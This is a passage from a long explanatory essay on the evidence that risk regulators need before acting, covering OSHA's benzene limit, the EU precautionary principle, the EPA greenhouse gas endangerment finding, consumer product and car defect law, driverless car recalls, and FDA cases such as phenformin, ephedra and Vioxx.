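The difference between the examples is smaller than it looks, because one gives the risk from a single drink and the other gives the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses a day for 70 years takes nearly 128,000 drinks, which raises the chance of death to about 1 in 8,000. At that rate, the supposedly trivial risk would have killed about 400 people a year in the US population of 1980. OSHA has since used one death per thousand workers over a working life as a rough guide to whether a risk is significant, which makes the period of exposure explicit.

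The limit stayed at 10 ppm while OSHA went back to estimate the risk. In 1987 it adopted 1 ppm again, this time estimating that a career of exposure at 10 ppm would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's example. Nicholson and Landrigan calculated in 1989 that exposures during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. Asking for an estimate was reasonable, since a rule without one might cost a great deal and save nobody, but workers bore the risk while OSHA produced it.

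### The European precautionary principle

European law gives authorities more freedom to act before injury is proven, but it also requires evidence. The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), from what is now the General Court of the European Union. Farmers were giving animals small doses of an antibiotic, virginiamycin, to speed their growth. Doctors feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and to related drugs, then spread to people. Hospitals needed those related drugs for infections nothing else could cure. In 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed.

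Pfizer objected that nobody had shown the practice had harmed a single patient. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had also found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug. The judges upheld the withdrawal anyway. They held that independent experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and politicians may then decide how much risk the public should have to accept. A court will overturn the politicians' choice only for an obvious error.

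The ministers could act before anyone was injured and without conclusive evidence from the experts. They could reject their own committee's conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. They cited, among other evidence, a Danish experiment in which bacteria passed resistance to one another inside live rats.

The judges ruled out measures based on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. Nobody can prove that a product carries no risk, so an authority that could act on conjecture could ban anything. The European principle therefore requires more than an inability to rule out harm. It is still easier to satisfy than the benzene test, because the authority need not show that a significant risk is more likely than not. European judges would probably have upheld OSHA's original limit, since leukaemia at high doses is evidence of danger and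 the ministers could have chosen how cautious to be about low doses.

### Greenhouse gases

The wording Congress adopted in 1977 later became the basis for American climate regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that an endangerment finding requires the EPA to judge both that a pollutant may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare and that emissions from the source cause or contribute to the pollution. If the EPA finds both, it has to regulate.

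In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's reasons for declining to decide whether greenhouse gases from vehicles met this test. The agency found in December 2009 that six of the gases did. It cited higher risks of illness and death, and damage to coasts, farming and water supplies. American vehicles produced about 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA conceded that it would normally expect a contributor to local pollution to account for a larger share, but reasoned that climate change has so many sources that each must cut its emissions.

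On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) mainly concerns the agency's legal authority. The agency interprets "air pollution" to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle an issue of vast economic and political importance. The EPA had proposed a further argument, that the climate science was too uncertain. It left that argument out of the final rule, although the administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science.

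The agency removed the finding by changing its view of which dangers the law covers, without deciding that the danger was improbable. Under its new reading of the law, better evidence about the climate would make no difference.

The EPA also argued that the standards were futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make the world only 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be, about a quarter of the recent variation in measured global temperature. A benefit that small would be hard to detect, but the comparison doesn't show that it would be worthless. The argument resembles the additive makers' claim that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous by itself to justify regulation. The EPA's position is stronger in one respect, because cars supplied most of the lead in the air, while American vehicles supply only a small part of the world's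 greenhouse gases.

Judges may also be less deferential than they were in *Ethyl*, where the majority gave great weight to the agency's reading of "will endanger". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves the best reading of a statute. The EPA relies on that ruling to discard its earlier interpretation, but under the same ruling the court need not defer to the new one. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), points out that Congress has never rejected the authority the EPA claimed in 2009 and has built on it in later laws.

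Public health groups challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit on the day it was published, and 24 states followed in March. According to Harvard EELP, states and environmental groups also asked the EPA in April to reconsider, because it had relied on technical analyses done after public comment closed. Wilkey had made much the same complaint about the lead studies.

The case has moved slowly, partly because the challengers wanted time for that reconsideration. Environmental groups asked the court to delay briefing proposals by 90 days, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. In July, most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post hostile to their case, called the request a stalling tactic. The litigation was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission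 Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

If the judges agree that the EPA lacks authority, Harvard EELP expects the ruling to prevent future administrations from regulating greenhouse gases under the act. It also thinks a narrow reading of the EPA's powers could expose industry to lawsuits. The Supreme Court is already considering whether federal law bars Colorado communities from seeking compensation for climate damage under state law. Such claims would bring back an actual-harm standard, because each community would have to prove its own losses and who caused them.

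## Product safety law: recalls, bans and driverless cars

Under the Clean Air Act, a single finding of danger obliges the EPA to regulate. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 is more gradual. It has four main triggers, each with its own test, and a danger can meet one years before another. The act covers most household goods, while cars and medicines have their own laws and agencies.

| Trigger | What the evidence must show | Who decides | Measure and speed |
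|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | A defect could create a substantial hazard, or the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | The company | A report within 24 hours |
| Substantial product hazard | A defect creates a substantial risk of injury | The safety commission, after a hearing | A recall, which can take years if the company fights it |
| Unreasonable risk | The expected injuries outweigh the burden of regulating | The commission, by making a rule | A safety standard or a ban, usually after years of work |
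| Imminent hazard | The risk of death, serious illness or severe injury is both imminent and unreasonable | A federal judge | Seizure, recall or a temporary order, as fast as the court will act |

### From a company's report to a court order

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2064* requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a defect could create a substantial hazard. A hazard is itself a risk of injury, so a company has to report the possibility of a risk.

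CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019) explains how the commission applies this duty. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate, normally for no more than 10 working days, but it should not wait for someone to get hurt. Test results, customer complaints, lawsuits and quality-control data can count as evidence. A power tool sold without adequate warnings is defective even if nobody has reported an injury. The company can deny in its report that anything is wrong, which makes reporting easier. It gains little by avoiding bad news, because the commission assumes the company knows whatever a reasonable investigation would have revealed. If a similar duty covered the blood-thinner chatbot, its developer would almost certainly have to report the 30 dangerous answers.

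To order a recall, the CPSC must find that a defect creates a substantial risk of injury. It considers the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk, any one of which may be enough. The CPSC says that even one defective item can qualify if the possible injury is serious or likely. It can then order the company to stop selling the product, and to repair it, replace it or refund buyers.

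A recall order requires a formal hearing, so the commission usually negotiates a voluntary plan instead. A judge can halt sales for up to 30 days at a time while a contested case continues. The commission does not have to compare the costs and benefits of a recall, but it does consider usefulness when deciding whether a product is defective. A knife is not defective just because its blade can injure someone, for example, since a blunt knife would be useless.

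A ban affects a whole industry and needs more justification. Under the U.S. Code's *Banned hazardous products* (2023), the commission must find that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that no feasible safety standard would protect the public. Courts have read "unreasonable" to require weighing the severity and likelihood of the injury against the burden that regulation places on makers and buyers.

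For the most urgent dangers, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2061* lets the commission go directly to federal court, even if it has other proceedings under way against the same product. Once it has filed the case, the commission can order the company to stop distribution without first holding a hearing, but it must withdraw the order if the judge finds no imminent hazard. The commission therefore needs evidence of a graver danger but can skip much of the procedure, which is sensible when people might die before a hearing ends.

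### The ban on foam insulation

The commission's attempt to ban urea-formaldehyde foam insulation shows how demanding the "unreasonable risk" trigger can be. Installers made the foam on site and pumped it into house walls, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas. CPSC's *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation* put the number of insulated homes at more than 500,000 and health complaints at about 1,600. People reported breathing difficulties, nausea and sore eyes, and a few went to hospital.

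In October 1976, a consumer office in Denver asked the commission to act. The commission issued its final ban in April 1982, and the Fifth Circuit struck it down in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

The commission's cancer estimate combined two sets of data. In an industry-funded experiment, 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million (ppm) of formaldehyde for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer. The commission also used measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam to calculate an average of 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation. The average in 103 homes without the foam was 0.03 ppm.

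The rats had breathed nearly 180 times as much formaldehyde as the average resident, so the commission used a computer model to estimate the risk at the lower dose. The model predicted between 0 and 51 extra cancers for every million people who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years.

The judges objected to both sets of data. Their best point was that 827 of the 1,164 homes belonged to people who had complained, yet the commission used the sample to estimate the risk in an average home. A Canadian study had found 0.054 ppm in foam-insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries, 0.040 in randomly chosen homes with the foam and 0.034 in homes without it. On those figures, sampling only worried owners would make the foam's contribution look more than three times as large as it was in the randomly chosen homes. The commission replied that the study did not account for how long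 ago the foam had been installed, but it never explained why it had not tested a random sample itself.

The court's criticism of the rat study is weaker. It called an experiment on 240 rats small and wrote that 20 more or fewer cancers would have altered the predicted risk "drastically". Standard cancer tests use about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, so this was a large one. Twenty fewer cancers would have cut the rate among the rats from 43% to 35%, and if the predicted risk had fallen in proportion, its upper limit would have dropped from 51 to about 41 in a million. A better objection is that rats that breathed 2.0 or 5.6 ppm had no statistically significant increase in cancer, which suggests that the risk might fall quickly at lower doses. The judges mentioned this only in a footnote.

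The manufacturers relied on 11 studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which had found a significant increase in cancer. The court rightly gave these studies little weight. If the risk was 51 in a million, it would cause about half a case of cancer among 10,000 people, which is too few for any study to detect.

The court also found that past injuries were not enough to uphold the ban. The judges accepted that the complaints identified "a real problem", but could not use them to estimate how likely an average household was to fall ill. The commission cited an expert committee that thought somewhat less than 20% of people might react to 0.25 ppm. The court called this finding "worth exactly nothing", because that level was about three times the average in insulated homes and the committee had not said how bad the reactions would be.

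The Fifth Circuit rejected the commission's cancer figure as too precise and its finding on irritation as not precise enough. In *Ethyl*, the court had let the EPA combine several inconclusive studies, but it required only a rational basis. Congress had told judges to review product safety rules more strictly, and the Fifth Circuit did so.

The CPSC asked for a rehearing, citing factual and legal errors. The Solicitor General, the government's top advocate, then declined to take the case to the Supreme Court, although CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* quotes him as saying he did not disagree with the merit of the ban. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen in 2004, mainly because of cancers among exposed workers. The commission was therefore right that formaldehyde can cause cancer in people, but the classification does not show whether the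 small amounts in these houses did.

### How many failures make a defect

American law regulates cars more through rules on defects than through bans. The Safety Act of 1966 required carmakers to notify owners of any safety-related defect, and since 1974 it has generally required free repairs as well. The leading case on what counts as a defect is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*.

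General Motors fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. The company blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures, and a statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503. Even that number was less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels.

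The judges held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. The number only has to be more than trivial, and what counts as significant depends on factors such as the failure rate of similar parts and the part's importance to safety. The government does not have to explain why the part fails. Normal operation includes careless but foreseeable use, because Congress wanted to protect ordinary drivers. The company can win by proving that the failures came from abuse it could not have foreseen, and the judges sent the case back for a trial on that question. By then almost seven years had passed since the consumer advocate Ralph Nader first reported an accident to the government.

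Under *Wheels*, the government must show past failures but not past injuries. It must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Carburetors*, made that easy to show when the danger is grave.

Some Chevrolets and Buicks had a badly fitted plug in the carburettor. If it came loose, gasoline could spill onto the engine and catch fire. General Motors acknowledged at least 665 fires but knew of no more than 15 injuries. Because most of the cars were off the road by then, it predicted at most three more. The company argued that such a small risk was reasonable.

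Judge Wright, who had written *Ethyl* the year before, disagreed. He considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable when the company admitted the defect and more fires were certain to occur. Past drivers had been lucky, and he saw no reason to rely on luck again. He also noted that, about seven years earlier, the safety agency had decided against a notice because General Motors predicted that the failures would decline, which proved badly wrong. The order only required the company to write to owners, so it was easier to justify when so few injuries were expected.

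The government had more trouble proving a defect when nothing visibly broke. In the 1980s it accused General Motors of selling compact "X-cars" whose rear brakes locked too early and caused skids. The trial court in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (D.D.C. 1987) accepted that enough failures would shift the burden of proof to the company, but drivers also skid in cars without defects, so a skid was not necessarily a brake failure. The government lost, and the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988) contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels of the earlier case. Driverless cars pose the same difficulty. When one brakes too late, investigators may find every part intact and have to work out whether a well-designed system would have stopped in time.

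Guidance on automated vehicles from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety agency, treats software and later updates as vehicle equipment (NHTSA, 2016). The agency considers software defective if engineers know the cause of a hazard, "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". The guidance cites *Wheels* and *Carburetors*, but both cases involved hundreds of failures, so a court might not go as far. The agency's reasoning is still sound, because counting failures is a way to infer a fault that nobody has identified, and it adds little once engineers can point to the faulty instruction.

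### California suspends Cruise

The best-known action against driverless cars followed a serious injury. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

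California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October, effective immediately. It found that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise officials had shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

The injury prompted the suspension, but the legal test concerned future safety. Cruise could carry passengers only while it held a permit, so the department did not have to show a significant number of failures or wait for a hearing. Regulators can stop a product much faster under a permit system than under a recall system. The department took 22 days to act, partly because of the dispute over what it had seen.

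Less serious events had led to a lighter measure. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars got in its way. After a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine that month, the department of motor vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November. It estimated that without a fix, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about five million miles, so the chance of at least one such crash by then was about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. A regulator that waited for several such crashes before acting would probably have let the cars drive tens of millions of miles.

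### The recalls of 2025 and a crash in 2026

Later recalls mostly followed minor crashes and near misses. In May 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, recalled the software in 1,212 cars after at least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which hurt anyone.

Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software in its 270 vehicles twice that month. The first recall followed a crash in Las Vegas that injured nobody. The second followed a collision in San Francisco, where a person on an electric scooter ran into a Zoox taxi and fell beside it, and the taxi began to move again. It did not touch the rider, who had only minor injuries from the fall. This was close to a repeat of the Cruise accident, but Zoox changed its software before any of its taxis dragged someone.

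In December 2025, two companies recalled driverless cars over traffic violations. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles after finding 62 cases in which they crossed the centre line or blocked a crossing near a junction, without causing a crash. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such cases, none of which injured a child.

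An actual injury prompted a federal investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. Investigators had to ask whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which raises the X-car problem again.

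None of these actions was based on a predicted fault alone, although NHTSA's guidance would allow that. Companies surely find and fix some faults in simulation before they cause problems on the road. But the recalls show that regulators and companies can act on near misses without waiting for a serious injury, at least when a recall costs the company little.

### What changes when the product is software

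A software recall costs little because the company can repair every car remotely. Waymo had already updated its whole fleet when it filed the recalls over barriers and school buses, so those filings mainly served to record the faults. By contrast, a recall of physical parts depends on owners responding. In 1969 General Motors offered free replacement wheels for about 50,000 trucks with campers or other special bodies, but by May 1974 it had replaced only about 66,000 wheels, roughly a third of those the offer covered. The D.C. Circuit cited a Senate report which found that 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid, but only 7.6% did in one case where General Motors refused to pay.

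A software repair can reach every car quickly and still fail to fix the problem. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update.

Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistakes. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart, because both misjudged how it would move while a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. Two years later, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could cross junctions where the lights were out, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind and cars stopped in the road.

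These events weaken the assumption that failures will appear gradually enough for regulators to count them and then act. Wheels from a bad batch break one by one, so regulators can intervene while most are still intact. A faulty software update could put the same dangerous behaviour into thousands of cars overnight, with no earlier failures to count. Companies can reduce this danger by updating a few cars first, though a rare fault may not appear in a small trial.

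Each update also makes the existing safety record less informative. To be 95% sure that a fault causes a crash less than once in 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without such a crash. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would take almost three years to cover that distance, and the company would replace the software many times before then. Driving on the road can reveal common faults quickly, but regulators have to rely largely on simulations, engineering analysis and near misses for rare and serious ones. NHTSA's guidance allows such evidence under its "known cause" route, while a strict count of failures would exclude most of it.

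## Drug law: who must prove safety, and when

In the United States, a drug maker must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas a carmaker can sell a new model without government approval, and regulators look for defects afterwards. To withdraw a drug already on sale, the FDA normally needs new evidence and a hearing, but in an emergency the government can act before hearing from the company. Dietary supplements, some of which act on the body much as drugs do, can go on sale without proof of safety.

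### Before sale

Congress took more than half a century to put the full burden of proof on drug makers, and it usually acted after a scandal. According to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), the first federal drug law, of 1906, let officials remove a medicine only if they proved that its label was false. From 1912 they could also act against false claims of a cure, but only if they proved that the seller intended to defraud. In one case, a former shirt salesman sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed a jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

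In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, killed 107 people. The next year, Congress passed an act requiring makers to show that a new drug was safe. But according to Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, a company could start selling 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected.

Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness. She thought the company's safety data were incomplete and held out against growing pressure. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of European children.

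The scandal helped pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Makers now had to prove that a drug was safe and, using well-controlled studies, that it worked. They could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, but that law relied on a reviewer raising objections in time. A drug whose reviewer was too overworked or timid to object could be sold under the old law but not under the new one.

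*Title 21—Food and Drugs* now requires a drug application to include full reports of the studies on safety and effectiveness. The FDA must refuse the application if there is too little information to show that the drug is safe. Missing evidence therefore counts against the maker, as it does under a cannot-rule-out standard, but the maker does not have to rule out harm. The FDA approves cancer drugs that kill some patients, because the disease would kill more. It weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use at a stated dose, so proof of effectiveness also matters when it judges safety.

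Requiring proof before sale delays good drugs, and patients who die waiting for one seldom know it could have helped them. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the flow of new drugs, though his critics thought the decline had begun earlier.

### After sale, and in an emergency

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as later amended, lets the FDA withdraw a drug's approval on two safety grounds. The first is that experience or tests show the drug to be unsafe. The second is that new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". For the second, the FDA needs only enough new evidence to overturn the maker's original proof of safety, and does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

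Either way, the company can demand a hearing first, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime. But if there is "an imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary of health can suspend the approval immediately and offer a quick hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this decision. James Lind Library's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* calls phenformin the only drug the government has removed this way.

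Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes, but it could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing the drug from the market in October 1976, and a consumer group petitioned for an emergency suspension on 22 April 1977. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May, with hearings due to start in October. On 25 July the secretary suspended the drug and gave doctors 90 days to move most patients to other treatments.

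Seven doctors and six patients sued. The judge, Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, listed the FDA's estimates:

- between 0.25 and 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 users;
- between 0.125 and 2 deaths a year for every 1,000 users, which was 5 to 80 times the rate for other widely used drugs known to kill some patients;
- between 4 and 60 deaths a month;
- between 10 and 700 deaths during the 6 to 12 months that an ordinary withdrawal could take.

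The last range is slightly off, since four deaths a month for six months would already make 24. The estimates were also very uncertain, with the highest death rate 16 times the lowest. But even the lowest was five times the usual rate, so the uncertainty mattered less than one might expect.

The plaintiffs argued that "imminent" meant a crisis, and that data available for years could hardly reveal one. Corcoran rejected both points. He adopted the D.C. Circuit's looser reading from pesticide law, under which "imminent" means that serious harm is likely before the ordinary process ends. He also accepted that the agency had grasped the size of the risk only after re-examining the old data that spring. Since the secretary's decision was rational, the law allowed him to suspend the drug before any hearing.

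The estimates also imply a benchmark. If 125 deaths per million users is five times the usual rate, the usual rate is 25 per million, and the upper figures give the same result. In the 1980s another health secretary, Margaret Heckler, declined to suspend the painkiller phenylbutazone and asked for stronger labels instead. The FDA thought the drug killed 16 users per million, and Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she considered this acceptable by the standard of the phenformin case. No statute mentions such a number, but officials need one to treat similar drugs consistently.

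### Ephedra: the agency must prove the risk

Under a 1994 law, the government treats dietary supplements as foods. Makers do not have to test them on people before selling them, and the FDA can remove one only if the agency proves that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests.

Ephedra, a plant containing stimulants called ephedrine alkaloids, was widely sold as an aid to weight loss and athletic performance. In 1997, after more than 800 reports of illness and injury, the FDA proposed to limit the dose and require warnings. Congress's auditors criticised the FDA's reliance on such reports, and in 2000 the agency withdrew the proposed dose limit. Reports kept arriving, and one of the largest sellers, Metabolife, turned out to have records of thousands of customer calls about health problems, including 3 deaths, 20 heart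 attacks, 24 strokes and 40 seizures. Supplement makers had no duty to report such events until Congress created one in late 2006.

FDA finally banned ephedra supplements in February 2004. Its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) states that the law does not require proof of "actual harm to specific individuals". FDA could have offered little such proof. The Legal Examiner's *10th Circuit Court of Appeals in Denver Rules on Ephedra* reports more than 150 deaths possibly linked to ephedra, but people who don't take it also have strokes and heart attacks. When the research organisation RAND reviewed the reports of harm for the government, it found only 21 serious cases in which investigators had reasonably excluded other explanations.

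The FDA relied mainly on studies showing that the stimulants raise blood pressure and heart rate, which makes strokes and heart attacks more likely. The best-supported benefit was modest, short-term weight loss, so the agency concluded that even a fairly small risk was unreasonable.

Nutraceutical, a company that sold low-dose ephedra, challenged the ban. The government's brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, by Clement, Keisler and colleagues, recounts the two rulings that followed. In 2005 a trial judge held that weighing risks against benefits forced makers to prove that their products were useful. She also held that the FDA had not proved that 10 mg a day was dangerous, and that it could not prove this merely by failing to find a safe dose.

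The Tenth Circuit reversed the decision in 2006. It reasoned that deciding whether a risk is unreasonable requires weighing it against the benefits, and that the FDA had itself gathered the evidence on both. No trial had tested ephedra at such a low dose, so an expert had calculated its effects from studies of adrenaline, a related but stronger stimulant. He concluded that 9 mg a day might be dangerous, and the judges accepted his method. They found that ephedra more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk at any dose.

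The Fifth Circuit had rejected the foam insulation ban under a similar "unreasonable risk" test, partly because the safety commission extrapolated from rat data. The FDA had an easier case because ephedra offered so little benefit. It also had a good reason for not having a trial, since makers had no duty to run one and the agency thought it unethical to expose volunteers to the risk.

The phenformin suspension took 94 days from the petition, while the ephedra ban took six years and eight months from the first proposal. Phenformin was probably more dangerous, but the main difference was that the secretary could rely on disputed estimates and hold the hearing later. The FDA had to complete its case against ephedra before it could remove any products from the market.

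### Vioxx: a warning in 2000, a withdrawal in 2004

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib, in May 1999. Older painkillers can cause bleeding ulcers, and Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Researchers gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of this class of drugs, reports that Vioxx cut serious stomach damage by about half.

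Vioxx also seemed to affect the heart. The results the FDA received in June 2000 showed heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The version published that November gave a smaller difference. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) warned readers in *Expression of Concern* of inaccuracies in the article, which had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group.

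VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation. Mukherjee (2001) reported that patients on Vioxx had 2.38 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have cut that risk by 58%. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which pooled the available studies, estimated that naproxen reduced the risk of heart attack by about 14%.

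In April 2002 the FDA and Merck added a warning to Vioxx's label. The proof of harm came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, compared 1,287 patients on Vioxx with 1,299 on placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a risk 1.92 times as high after allowing for time in the trial. The difference appeared only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, four years and three months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, complained that the discovery came "only by happenstance".

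Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), by David Graham of the FDA and colleagues, estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying APPROVe's excess of 16 cases per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. It is almost certainly too high, because many users took Vioxx for only weeks, while patients in the trial took it for up to three years.

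The table shows when each standard could first have justified a withdrawal.

| What the FDA must show | Evidence | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx is no longer shown to be safe | VIGOR | June 2000 |
| Vioxx probably causes heart attacks | Pooled trials | End of 2000 |
| The same, without using trials | British patient records | About May 2001 |
| Vioxx has injured people | APPROVe | September 2004 |

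The second date is debatable. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* found that trials completed by the end of 2000 already showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack. But in 2001 a group that included Merck employees pooled the company's trials and found no excess risk over placebo.

The third date comes from Moslemzadeh and colleagues, who used British family doctors' records to compare each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that patient's use in earlier periods. Two years of data were enough to reveal a link. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they acknowledge that their method exaggerates the risk when prescriptions are rising, as they would be for a new drug.

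The first row is the hardest to blame on the wording of the law, because the FDA already had the "not shown to be safe" standard in 2000 and did not use it. Withdrawing the drug would have been a drastic response to a trial with a plausible innocent explanation, and patients with ulcers would have lost a useful drug. The obvious step was to make Merck run a large trial on heart risk, but the FDA had no general power to order one after approval until 2007. A standard that is easy to meet may achieve little if the only action it allows is one that officials are reluctant to take.

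Vioxx might even have qualified as an imminent hazard. In the APPROVe trial, it was linked to about 7 extra cardiovascular events a year for every 1,000 patients, compared with at most 4 cases of lactic acidosis for every 1,000 users of phenformin. Lactic acidosis was far deadlier, and deaths in APPROVe were similar in the Vioxx and placebo groups. But lactic acidosis was rare enough for doctors to suspect the drug when they saw a case, while a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis would not have seemed unusual.

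### How regulators search the reports

Doctors, patients and companies send the FDA reports of illnesses that follow the use of a drug. The agency cannot calculate a rate of injury from them, because it does not know how many cases went unreported. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of serious reactions do. Analysts therefore ask whether an illness makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) measures this:

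PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the illness, and *b* is the number of other reports about the drug. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a rule that regulators still widely use. A drug and an illness count as a signal if there are at least three reports linking them, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which is used to test whether chance could explain the difference, is at least 4.

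Suppose the FDA has 1,000 reports about a new painkiller and 100,000 about other drugs.

| Illness | a | b | c | d | PRR | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 25 | 975 | 500 | 99,500 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Heart attack | 50 | 950 | 3,000 | 97,000 | 1.7 | No |

For liver failure, 2.5% divided by 0.5% gives 5. If the painkiller were like other drugs, the FDA would expect 5 reports of liver failure and 30 of heart attacks. The FDA has 20 more of each than expected, but only liver failure produces a signal, because 20 extra reports hardly stand out when 30 are expected. This is a large part of why reports were a poor way to detect the danger of Vioxx.

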